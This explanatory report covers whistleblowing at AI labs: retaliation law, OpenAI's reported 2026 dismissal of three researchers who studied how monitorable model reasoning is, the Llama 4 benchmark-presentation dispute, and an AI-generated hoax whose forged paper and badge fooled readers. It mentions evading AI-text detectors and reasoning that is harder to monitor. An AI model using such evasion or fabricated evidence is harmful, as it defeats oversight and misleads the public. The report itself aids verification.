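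Requiring people to report first also assumes that a competent authority exists. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the AI Office's full powers to investigate and enforce took effect in August 2026, so this is now a fair assumption in the EU for breaches of the AI Act. It is a poor assumption in Britain, though British law partly makes up for this by accepting an earlier report to the employer. However, reporting to the employer warns the company and gives it time to prepare a reply or hide the evidence.

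Asking an engineer to report before posting therefore seems reasonable in Paris, but much less so in London. In either city, an engineer who cannot wait can reduce the danger by posting only that the lab has left a powerful model badly protected, and sending the details to someone who can get the servers secured.

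## Telling retaliation from dismissal for misconduct

Employers seldom admit to dismissing someone over a disclosure. They usually cite poor performance, a breach of policy or a loss of trust, and sometimes the stated reason is true, because a person who reports a real danger can also break the rules. American courts have a method for distinguishing retaliation from dismissal for misconduct, but it helps only people whose disclosure the law protects.

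### What each side has to prove

Most employees of American AI labs work "at will", meaning the employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. A lab that dismisses a researcher because it no longer trusts her does not have to prove that she did anything wrong, unless she can connect the dismissal to a protected disclosure.

Suppose an engineer tells California's Attorney General that her lab skipped a test that its safety framework required. A month later, the lab dismisses her for copying 400 confidential files to her own laptop. Under SB 53, California's general whistleblower law and Sarbanes-Oxley, a court would take the case in two steps:

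1. The engineer must show that her report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. She needs to show only that this is more likely than not, and the report need not have been the main reason.
2. The lab must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. This is a higher standard, and the court has to find the lab's version highly probable.

The lab could therefore lose even if she did copy the files. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), a paint salesman said he was fired for reporting that his supervisor had told him to spoil slow-selling paint by tinting it the wrong colour. The company said it fired him for poor sales. California's Supreme Court held that he did not have to prove this explanation false, because an employer can have both a genuine reason and a retaliatory one.

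Under some statutes, the employee also doesn't have to prove hostility. Trevor Murray, an analyst at the bank UBS, lost his job after telling his supervisor that colleagues were pressing him to slant his research. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley does not require proof of "retaliatory intent". A manager who dismisses a whistleblower without ill will, to restore calm in the team, may still have broken the law.

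Other laws require a stronger link between the report and the dismissal. New York's statute forbids dismissal "because" of a report, which is harder to prove than that the report contributed to the dismissal. In Britain, a dismissal is automatically unfair only if the disclosure was the sole or main reason for it.

### How courts infer the reason

Few managers write down that they are punishing someone for a report, so courts usually have to infer it from circumstances.

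A dismissal soon after a report looks suspicious. Since 2024, California's general whistleblower law has presumed retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days, though the employer can rebut the presumption. But the engineer may have copied the files to support her report, so her dismissal could closely follow the report even if the lab fired her only for the copying. The lab would have a much stronger defense if it could prove that it began investigating her before she reported anything.

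Comparable cases are often better evidence than timing. The lab would have a strong defence if it had dismissed three other engineers for copying similar files and none of them had ever complained. If it had only warned them, its defence would probably fail.

Courts also look at whether the employer's explanation has changed. If a lab first calls the dismissal a redundancy, then blames poor performance, and mentions the files only after the engineer sues, it will struggle to persuade a court that the files were the reason. Adding detail to an earlier explanation is less suspicious, since a company may learn more as it investigates.

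### OpenAI dismisses Korbak, Wang and Balesni

All three researchers worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni studied "monitorability", people's ability to follow a model's written reasoning and notice harmful plans in it. Both also worked on the investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had brought in METR as an outside investigator, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. Wang was a programme manager who helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

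On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that the design of OpenAI's new Astra model made its reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI suspected a leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, the company's security team called the three researchers into meetings that month and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team suspected them of giving details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, and reportedly found chats with him that were set to delete automatically.

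OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October. The company told the Journal that they had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). It also told CBS News in a statement that they had acted "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

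A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny being the source for The Information's article, which they say undermined their efforts to get companies to agree limits on unmonitorable models. They write that Korbak tried to follow OpenAI's policies on outside investigators while the company was still developing them "in real time". They say that Balesni, who was seeking commitments from several companies to keep models monitorable, discussed this with board members and executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from anything he shared.

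Wang's case is different. According to the letter, an executive had given her access to their email for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked IT to remove it, but IT did not, and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni each described on X what OpenAI had told them. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said the company told him verbally, but not in writing, that the reason was his communication with METR. Wang said she was told the reason was the email. Koch and his co-authors report that Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

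OpenAI responded on 9 October with the public defence described earlier. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to the news site TechCrunch, a research leader had praised the three and written, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports a spokesperson's claim that the investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken.

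Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October about the dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked 11 groups of questions, including what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups. They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They wanted answers by 13 November, but members of the minority party cannot compel a company to reply. OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer by early December, and none of the three appears to have sued.

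### Where the two accounts differ

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI | Status | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was talking to METR part of Korbak's job? | Yes, he was its technical contact | Brought METR in; has not publicly denied his role | Apparently agreed | The messages assigning him the role |
| Did Korbak tell METR more than he was allowed to? | No | All three broke "clear policies" | Disputed | The policies as they stood that summer, and his messages to METR |
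| Did Balesni share sensitive information? | No, he removed it first | As above | Disputed | The material he sent, and his messages to his managers |
| Did Wang misuse an executive's email? | No, she opened one message by accident | No public details | Disputed in general terms | Access logs, her IT requests and her message to the executive |
| Who was The Information's source? | Not them; they do not know who | Has not publicly named anyone | Undisclosed | The investigation file, or the source coming forward |
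| What did the Signal chats contain? | Not discussed in the letter | Has not published them | Undisclosed | Any surviving messages, and Greenblatt's testimony |
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | For putting safety first and working with outsiders | For losing the company's trust by mishandling information | Disputed | The decision-makers' messages, and OpenAI's treatment of others who did the same |

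The evidence suggests that contact with outside safety organisations contributed to at least two of the dismissals. Korbak and Balesni both say OpenAI told them so, and the spokesperson's statement that the misconduct went "beyond" such sharing implies that the sharing was part of the case. Agence France-Presse also reported that the alleged violations included work involving an outside evaluator (*OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI can accept all this and still deny punishing anyone for "speaking out", because it can treat an unauthorised disclosure to an evaluator as a security breach.

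OpenAI's public explanation has not clearly changed. It has cited sensitive information from the start, and its early reference to "accessing" information is consistent with Wang's later account of the email. But the explanation is so general that it could cover almost any facts that emerged later. Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the communication with METR, which seems to conflict with what Korbak says the company told him.

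The researchers' account also has gaps. Their letter does not mention Greenblatt, Signal or the request for their phones, although the reported meetings took place before they wrote it. People also use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, so using them doesn't prove a leak, but it does remove evidence that could have cleared the three or confirmed OpenAI's suspicion.

The timing of the dismissals is weak evidence for either side. On 10 September, Balesni posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone, and the next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did. OpenAI dismissed them within three weeks. But the leak inquiry reportedly followed an article of 1 September, so the posts may not have started it, though they could have affected its outcome. OpenAI could clarify this by disclosing when the inquiry began and when it first focused on the three people.

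According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July petition calling for tools to slow AI development. OpenAI did not dismiss most of them, so public support for caution was not by itself enough to get someone dismissed. A closer comparison would be with colleagues who talked to METR or Redwood just as freely but had never criticised the company. If they kept their jobs, OpenAI's explanation would look much weaker.

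### Telling an evaluator more than the company wants

Companies invite evaluators in so that outsiders will trust the results, but they also decide what those evaluators can see. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI in a letter why METR and Redwood had received data from only a limited period, and whether the company had refused any of their requests. The letter cited one of Korbak's posts on X in a footnote. This shows that how much access the evaluators had was already a political problem for OpenAI while the company was investigating Korbak, but it doesn't show that anyone dismissed him for that reason.

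Suppose a lab gives an evaluator two weeks of logs, and an employee mentions that the worst behaviour happened in the third week. Without that remark, the evaluator might publish a misleadingly reassuring report. But the employee has revealed information the lab chose to withhold, and if the lab's rules forbid this, the lab has a plausible case for misconduct.

Neither California's whistleblower laws nor the US federal immunity for trade secrets covers disclosures to outside evaluators. If Korbak's messages to METR were the only reason for his dismissal, he might lose a retaliation claim at the first step even if everything he says is true. He would have a better claim if he had also reported to a manager that OpenAI was breaking the law, for instance by misdescribing its compliance with its own framework, and could show that the report contributed to his dismissal.

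The employee's position therefore depends mostly on what the company authorised. A lab that dismisses people for exceeding their authority should be able to produce a rule that predates the conduct. OpenAI calls its policies "clear", while the researchers say the company was still writing them. Dated copies of those policies would be the most useful documents OpenAI could release, and it could probably release them without revealing anything about its models.

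The companies have a legitimate interest here. An evaluator may also work with rivals, and a description of a new model design could be very valuable to them. Redwood's involvement in the Hugging Face investigation didn't necessarily entitle Greenblatt to learn about Astra's design. But according to Koch and his co-authors, Altman had called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea" on 12 September. Staff who heard that might reasonably have thought the company wanted them to share more.

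### Two earlier dismissals

In April 2024, after an internal investigation, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on methods for controlling future AI systems, and his colleague Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Silicon UK reported at the time that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* added a political explanation, that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman five months before.

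Aschenbrenner disputed the leak, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers for feedback. He gave a fuller account that June, which the blogger thezvi introduced in *OpenAI #8* with the caveat "at least according to Leopold". Aschenbrenner said he had earlier written a memo about OpenAI's poor security against foreign spies and sent it to board members. By his account, the company told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than just warned. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

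If Aschenbrenner could prove that conversation took place, it would settle both questions in the legal test by showing that the memo contributed to his dismissal and that OpenAI would otherwise only have given him a warning. He would still have had to show that the law protected the memo, which was difficult in 2024 because weak security at an AI lab did not necessarily break any rule. SB 53 might protect a covered employee who sent a similar memo today if the memo described a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

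The second case began with a dispute over "adult mode", a planned feature that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. Ryan Beiermeister, a senior executive responsible for product policy, opposed the launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, which Sayidali and colleagues place within weeks of her objections. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false", KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports.

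Beiermeister and OpenAI disagree about whether the misconduct happened at all, whereas Aschenbrenner and OpenAI apparently agree that he shared a document but disagree about whether it was confidential. The records that matter in Beiermeister's case are the colleague's complaint, the investigator's notes, and any that show how OpenAI treated other executives accused of the same thing. The complaint would strongly support the company's account if it was made before she opposed adult mode, but would need much more scrutiny if it came afterwards from someone working on the launch.

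Sayidali and colleagues argue that "almost no one can prove her firing was retaliation", and use the case to support stronger laws. The case shows how hard such a claim is to prove from outside. But outsiders also cannot rule out that OpenAI dismissed her for the reason it gave, and a discrimination complaint should not be taken less seriously because the accused person had been right about a product.

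### Why companies give so few details

OpenAI gave little detail about any of these dismissals. Companies have several ordinary reasons for withholding details. A mistaken accusation could lead to a defamation claim. If the company later refines its explanation in court, the employee's lawyers will present the difference as a sign that it was lying. Naming the leaked information may spread it further, and describing the investigation may help the next leaker. Where a colleague has complained, as in Beiermeister's case, that person deserves privacy too.

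A company would receive the same legal advice whether its reasons for a dismissal were real or invented, and it would probably publish the same short statement about policies and trust. Its silence is therefore weak evidence either way. The silence of dismissed employees is also weak evidence, because they may withhold messages due to a confidentiality agreement or a possible lawsuit.

Outsiders can infer more from silence once the ordinary reasons for it no longer apply. Korbak, Wang and Balesni have already published their version under their own names, so protecting their privacy is no longer a good reason for OpenAI not to say which rule each of them supposedly broke. The company could also show the investigation file in confidence to someone both sides trust. Observers would have some reason to doubt OpenAI's account if it refused to do this, and to doubt the researchers' account if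 they opposed the release of their own messages.

### The effect on colleagues who stayed

Korbak and his co-authors wrote that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Wang warned that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". They knew these colleagues well but had already left the company and had an interest in the conclusion. They did not quote anyone who had stopped speaking.

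Similar complaints predate the October dismissals. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly advanced AI, and said the company's communications and lobbying teams were gaining influence. His account makes the researchers' claim more believable, but it also means that the dismissals may not have caused all of the caution that staff now feel.

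There is also some evidence of openness. In his 11 September post criticising OpenAI, Korbak also wrote that he was "very happy" the company allowed him to say such things. OpenAI told staff in its memo that it would always encourage them to raise concerns, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company denies abandoning its safety commitments. In November, employees still told Axios anonymously about their fears over unreleased models. This shows that the dismissals did not silence everyone, but the anonymity is consistent with people becoming more afraid to speak under their own names.

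Better evidence would come from comparing how many named employees criticised the company in public, how many used its hotline, and how often staff contacted METR without a manager's approval before and after 1 October. A fall in the last figure would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI might see it as proof that staff had started following the rules.

The dismissals seem likely to have some chilling effect even if all three were justified. A researcher at OpenAI who reads the company's statements learns that three colleagues lost their jobs for mishandling information, and that the security team reportedly asked to look through their personal phones, but not which messages broke the rules. The safest response is to talk to outside evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce that fear by setting out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, as the three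 asked in their letter.

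## Checking a claim posted on social media

Korbak, Wang and Balesni posted under their own names, and OpenAI agrees that it employed them. Other accusations come from anonymous accounts, so a checker must first find out whether the author ever worked at the company.

The Associated Press, an American news agency, bans its reporters from quoting social media posts unless they know the poster's real identity. Reuters' *Reporting from the Internet and Using Social Media* (2020) tells journalists not to use anything from the internet unless they can verify where it came from.

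Human rights investigators can use the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), a guide from the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR). Fortuna's *Berkeley Protocol* (2025) lists the guide's six phases as online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis. Investigators therefore save material before verifying it.

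Suppose an anonymous account posts on X: "I left the lab's safety team in May. Managers cut the bioweapons test from three weeks to four days, and two of my colleagues quit over it. Leadership doesn't care who gets hurt."

### Saving the post and identifying its author

The checker should save the post immediately, because the author may delete it within hours. The copy should include the web address, the time, the account's profile, the replies and any attached files in their original format. An independent web archive should save the page too, since anyone can fake a screenshot. OHCHR warns that investigators cannot rely on material to establish facts if they collected or preserved it unsoundly. Even a sound copy proves only that somebody posted the words, and it will not show anything the author edited out before the checker saved it.

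The next task is to reach the author. The golden rule in Nieman Lab's *A look inside the BBC's verification hub* (2012) is to get the person who posted the material on the phone. Mark Jones, then an editor at Reuters, recommended checking the "online footprint" that almost everyone leaves, according to *Use social media to verify user-generated content, says Reuters global community editor*. An AI researcher's footprint might include papers, conference talks and code. A new account has no footprint, but this is weak evidence of fraud, because a genuine insider who feared dismissal would also open a new account.

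Someone who posts a claim can stay anonymous to the public but identify themselves to the person checking it. *Section 3*, the accuracy chapter of the BBC's editorial guidelines, tells journalists to resist when a source of serious allegations wants to hide their identity from a senior editor. If the source insists, the BBC may not broadcast the information. Readers of an anonymous post don't have this safeguard.

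The checker must then confirm the author's job, team and dates of employment. A contract, a payslip or a former colleague can help. A LinkedIn profile is only a starting point, since people write their own. Someone who left in May could not have watched a test in July, and someone who sold advertising may know little about bioweapons tests. This step often fails because the company won't discuss its staff, and asking about a particular person could expose them.

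### What the author claims and how they know it

The example post combines a factual claim about a test, a report of two resignations and a judgement about motive, and each needs its own evidence. Confirming the resignations does not confirm the reason for them or that the test took four days. However, a checker who looks only at each claim separately can miss that the post as a whole is misleading. For example, the test might have taken four days because the lab had automated it.

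For each claim, the checker should ask whether the author ran the test, read the report or heard about it from a colleague. Reuters' *Standards & Values* tells journalists to weigh an unnamed source's track record, position and motive. According to Poynter's *Romenesko Memos*, AP grants anonymity only for vital information, not opinion or speculation, so the author's remark about leadership would not qualify.

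Many anonymous authors never reply, so the checker has to guess how they knew. Others may lie about having witnessed what they describe. Questions about routine details, such as which team booked the computers for the test, can expose an impostor, but only if the checker can find out the right answer.

### Documents and independent witnesses

The checker should ask for the original file of any document and how the author got it, then show it to someone who knows what such documents normally look like. AP requires reporters to explain, as far as possible, how they obtained a leaked document that a story depends on. OpenAI's exit papers show how much a document can settle. But honest authors may have kept no files, or may fear that sharing them would breach a contract. A genuine file can also mislead if it is an early plan that managers later changed.

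Two or more sources are better than one, and Reuters publishes news from a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases. BBC journalists who want to rely on one unnamed source for a serious allegation must refer the proposal to the BBC's editorial policy and legal advisers, who consider whether the source was in a position to know and whether anyone has asked the accused for a response.

A second witness adds much less evidence if they learned of the four-day test from the post's author. It is also better for the checker to choose whom to approach, because the author may suggest friends. There may be nobody else to ask on a team of five, and staff who fear dismissal may not answer.

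### The company's answer, and corrections

A reporter checking a post should ask the lab a specific question, such as "On what dates did the bioweapons test of this model begin and end, and how long did your policy require it to last?" If asked only whether it takes safety seriously, the lab will say yes. The reporter should leave out details that only two or three employees could know, because the lab might use them to identify the post's author.

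The checker then compares the company's reply with each claim. If the claim is that a test took four days, "The test ran from 2 to 23 April" is a specific denial that a single dated file could disprove, while "We test every model thoroughly" does not deny the claim at all. A claim that the company leaves unanswered may still be false, as with OpenAI's silence about its dismissals. A specific denial can also be wrong, because a spokesperson may be repeating what a manager told them.

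The BBC says journalists who cannot verify material should usually tell the audience so and attribute it. It also says they should correct serious errors promptly and explain what was wrong, though it acknowledges that corrections rarely get as much attention as the original story. A correction on one website doesn't change copies elsewhere.

### The Llama 4 post

Meta released two of its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. The next day, an anonymous author who claimed to work on them posted on 1point3acres, a Chinese-language forum in North America. Users soon shared the post on Reddit, where many doubted it was authentic.

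The author accused Meta's leadership of suggesting that staff mix benchmark test sets into post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model. Benchmarks are standard tests for comparing models, so training on their questions would be like giving a student the exam in advance. The table lists the author's claims separately, as translated in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*.

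| Claim | Evidence | Where that leaves the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The internal model was far behind the best open models | Users found poor results with the released models; Meta blamed unfinished installations | Plausible |
| Leaders suggested training on test sets | No document or independent witness; Meta denied that it had trained on them | Unconfirmed |
| The author resigned and asked to be left off the technical report | The author's word | Unconfirmed |
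| Meta's "VP of AI" resigned for the same reason | The author had only heard this | Unsupported |

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, replied that the claim about test sets was "simply not true and we would never do that". The denial is specific, but the author had accused leaders only of suggesting the practice, and Al-Dahle did not address whether anyone had. DataFunTalk's *Meta AI VP Responds to Llama 4 Controversies* reports that Licheng Yu, who led one stage of Llama 4's training, also denied overfitting to test sets. His denial carries some weight because he worked on the training and gave his name, though he was a Meta employee and may not have known about every stage.

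Outside tests could not show whether the claim was true. VentureBeat reported that Llama 4 Maverick scored 16% in one user's run of a 225-task coding benchmark, well below older models of similar size. A model that had memorised popular benchmarks might do badly on a different one, but a weak or badly installed model might too. A better check would compare Maverick's scores on well-known questions with its scores on new ones of equal difficulty. Even a large gap wouldn't prove that managers cheated, because benchmark questions circulate online and can enter training data by accident.

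Independent researchers did find a different problem. Meta had advertised a high score for Maverick on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Nathan Lambert, a former Meta researcher, pointed out that the score came from a version "optimized for conversationality" that the public could not download. Meta had called it an "experimental chat version" beside the score, but LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to win votes (quoted in Willison, 2025). When The Verge asked about this, Meta replied that it experimented with all kinds of versions. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* calls that answer evasive, but notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models.

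Lambert's evidence came from Meta's download page, so it didn't depend on the anonymous author. It showed that Meta had presented a score misleadingly, but not that Meta had trained on test questions. The translated post doesn't mention LMArena.

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had raised its scores by running different models on different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. This supports Lambert's finding and suggests that Meta switched models for more than one benchmark. But LeCun did not say that anyone had trained on test sets. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he had little to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues or the press had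 told him.

The claim about the vice-president is the weakest. Readers took the vice-president to be Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta. She had announced on 1 April, before the models came out, that she would leave at the end of May. Fortune (2025) quoted her explanation that it was time "to create space for others". A week later, Fortune (2025) reported that a separate team had built Llama 4. Pineau also publicly promoted the models after announcing her departure. She could still have known about problems before the release, and people don't always give their real reasons for leaving.

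### How one post becomes several sources

Anyone who searched for the Llama 4 allegation that month would have found plenty of articles that seemed to support it, but many of them were based on the same forum post.

Some writers made the evidence sound stronger as they repeated it. The original author had "heard" that an unnamed vice-president resigned over the benchmarks. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* reported that the author had claimed Pineau's resignation was "directly linked" to them. DataFunTalk's *Llama 4 Open‑Source Release Marred by Performance Failures and Alleged Training‑Data Cheating* attributed the accusations to "multiple internal employees". AI News credited an anonymous account that a former Meta employee had shared on Substack. This was almost certainly the same post, because it had the same end-of-April deadline and the same request to be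 left off the technical report, but a reader could easily think it came from a second whistleblower.

Journalists call it circular reporting when a later story seems to confirm the one it came from. A checker can detect it by following each article's links back to the earliest version and comparing their details. If two accounts share an unusual detail and neither adds anything new, they probably have one origin. A second author who describes a different meeting or supplies a new document may be independent, but could still have read the first post.

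The same problem affects confirmations. Slashdot and The Decoder both reported LeCun's remarks, but both relied on the same interview. Slashdot's headline, which included the words "Confirms Llama 4 Benchmark Manipulation", is accurate about the switched models but could lead readers to think LeCun had confirmed the anonymous post.

Tracing a claim to its source is harder when writers don't include links or the original disappears. The checker may then have to compare the articles' dates and wording, and should count them as one source until there is evidence otherwise.

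### The food-delivery hoax

On 2 January 2026, someone using a new Reddit account called Trowaway_whistleblow accused an unnamed food-delivery company of cheating customers and drivers. The poster claimed to be a software engineer who was about to leave the company. The worst accusation was that the company gave drivers a "desperation score" and hid well-paid orders from those who would accept low pay. The post received about 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X got more than 36 million views.

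Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes how the journalist Casey Newton checked the claim. He contacted the poster through Reddit, and they moved to Signal. The poster answered within minutes but would not give a name. The poster sent a picture of an Uber Eats badge as proof of employment, and it looked plausible to Newton.

The next morning the author sent an 18-page technical paper marked "Confidential", full of charts and formulas. It initially fooled Newton, who lacked the technical knowledge to see that parts of it were nonsense. But the paper backed up every accusation in the post, including some unrelated to the scoring system it was supposed to describe. A real engineering document would seldom match a whistleblower's complaints so closely.

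Newton then asked for current or former colleagues who could explain the paper. "Not really," the author replied. The reply was suspicious but not conclusive, because a frightened insider might say the same. Newton uploaded the badge to Google's Gemini, which returned the message, "Most or all of this image was edited or generated with Google AI." When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the author said goodbye and deleted his Signal account a few hours later. A former engineer at a ride-sharing company also read the paper and pointed out mistakes.

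Asking for the author's identity did the most to expose the hoax. The badge test showed that the supposed proof of employment was fake, and the engineer could judge the paper better than Newton could. The author had also tried to rush Newton by saying that other reporters had the document. Newton would have fallen for the hoax if he had given in to that pressure and published before checking.

The companies' public denials were less useful, because a guilty company could have said the same things. Uber Eats and DoorDash both denied that the post was about them or that they did what it described. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, said he would fire anyone who thought such practices acceptable (Pringle, 2026). As far as anyone knows, these denials were true. Contact with Uber helped more. The post named no company, but the badge and the paper both pointed to Uber, so reporters who had them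 knew whom to ask. *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* (Jones, 2026) credits communications with Uber and AI detectors with revealing the scheme.

Some news outlets had already lent the post credibility, according to Jones. The Verge, which helped expose the hoax, had earlier published a short item asking readers which company they thought the post was about. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* found that The Verge had not updated that item, though its newer article linked to it. Readers who followed the link would have found the hoax presented as an open question.

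The post was believable partly because delivery companies had behaved badly before. Platformer mentions DoorDash's theft of drivers' tips and the secret system Uber used to evade law enforcement. Such a record makes a new accusation more plausible, but a hoaxer can also use it to judge what people will believe. Exposing the fake evidence left the accusation unsupported, though it did not rule out that some delivery company scores its drivers' desperation.

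### What generated evidence is worth

People forged documents long before AI. In 2004, the American broadcaster CBS relied on forged papers in a report about President George W. Bush's military service. In 2017, Russian military intelligence leaked real emails from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign mixed with fake ones, which made the fakes more convincing.

The main change is that forging evidence now takes much less time. Newton writes that an 18-page technical paper would once have seemed credible largely because few people would spend so long on a prank. Now someone can generate the paper in minutes and a badge in seconds. A document's length, professional layout and technical vocabulary are therefore very weak evidence that it is real. A screenshot of an internal chat is even weaker evidence, since anyone can fake one without AI by editing a web page before capturing it.

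A document is stronger evidence if readers can check its contents against something the author does not control. A second employee might find the same file on the company's system, or the company might admit that it is real. A leaked launch plan might contain an unpublished date that later proves correct. One correct detail does not authenticate the rest, because a forger can mix real information with false information, as happened in the Macron leak.

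The ease of producing documents with AI also harms genuine whistleblowers, because a company can call an authentic document a fake and readers may believe it. A checker should ask the company which parts are false, because suggesting that a document "may be AI-generated" does not deny its contents.

Detection tools help with only part of the problem. Gemini can recognise SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's tools add to images. A positive result is good evidence that someone used Google's AI on an image, but it doesn't prove that the whole image is fake. A real employee's photo of a real badge might also test positive if the employee used such a tool to blur the name. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because a forger could have used another company's tool. Asking a chatbot whether it made an image is unreliable if there is no watermark for it to look for.

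Text is harder to check. According to Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*, The Verge ran the 586-word Reddit post through several detectors and chatbots. Copyleaks, GPTZero, Pangram, Gemini and Claude rated it as probably AI-written, ZeroGPT and QuillBot classified it as human-written, and ChatGPT's answer was inconclusive. In June 2026, the newsletter Indicator described a deliberate attempt to fool Pangram, in which the detector labelled 504 of 588 AI-generated samples (86%) as human. The error rate would be much lower for text that wasn't designed to escape detection, but a determined hoaxer would probably try to evade the detector, as the tester did.

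Anthropic has begun watermarking the text Claude writes, according to CJR. The watermark may help identify Claude's text, but not text from models without one. Specialists can still catch technical mistakes, as the former ride-sharing engineer did, but newer models will probably make fewer.

Even a perfect AI-text detector would show only whether a post was written with AI, not whether its claims are true. An engineer might use a chatbot to translate a true account into English, or to disguise a writing style that colleagues would recognise. A liar can write a false account without AI.

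## What courts, regulators and encyclopedias accept as evidence

A journalist checking a post wants to know whether it is true. Courts, regulators and Wikipedia editors usually have narrower questions, so a post that is enough for one of them can be useless to another.

Suppose a test engineer leaves Northgate, an invented AI lab in California, and posts on X under her own name: "I ran bioweapons tests at Northgate until May. In April my director, Paul Reyes, told me to cut the test of our new model from three weeks to four days. We promised three weeks in our published safety framework. A colleague told me Reyes hid the change from the board. He doesn't care who gets hurt." Northgate is a large developer under California's SB 53, which requires it to keep the promises in its framework.

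### What counts as a reasonable belief

American whistleblower law would not protect the post. But suppose the engineer had told California's Attorney General the same things in April, while she still worked at Northgate, and the lab had punished her for it. A court deciding whether the law protected her report would ask whether she had reasonable cause to believe that Northgate shortened the test, and would not need to establish that it did.

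Much of the case law on this question concerns the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which uses similar wording. In the leading decision, *Sylvester v. Parexel International* (2011), the US Department of Labor's Administrative Review Board, which decides whistleblower appeals, revived the complaints of two people who had lost their jobs after reporting that data in drug trials was false.

The test has a subjective part, what the employee actually thought, and an objective part, what a reasonable person with the same facts, training and experience would have thought. The engineer would fail the subjective part if she knew that Northgate had legally dropped the three-week promise in March and reported a breach anyway to embarrass Reyes. Under the objective part, a test engineer can probably rely on what her director told her, but a court might expect more of a compliance lawyer.

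The law protects someone who passes both parts even if they turn out to be wrong. If another team had run the remaining 17 days of tests without telling the engineer, Northgate would have broken no promise, but her belief would still have been reasonable. The Administrative Review Board also held that employees can report a violation that is about to happen if they know facts that make it likely. They don't have to prove every legal element of a fraud.

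Courts can still reject an employee's belief that a company committed fraud if they think the facts behind it are too slight. In *Beacom v. Oracle America, Inc* (2016), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, adopted the Sylvester test but ruled against an employee who thought Oracle was defrauding its investors. Oracle had missed its projections by no more than $10 million, which the court considered minor for a company with billions in revenue. Proskauer's *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Rejection of Employee’s SOX Claim* (2023) describes a similar loss for an Office Depot analyst who had treated two possible accounting errors as signs of securities fraud.

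Appeals courts disagree about how much of a fraud the employee must describe. The law review article *Reckoning Retaliation* proposes a compromise that would require the employee to have a reasonable belief about at least one element of the fraud. This standard would suit AI staff, because an engineer may know that a lab's public statement about testing is false without knowing what its executives wanted investors to think.

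Since the law protects honest mistakes, a ruling that someone's belief was reasonable is only modest evidence that their claim is true.

### Getting the post into court

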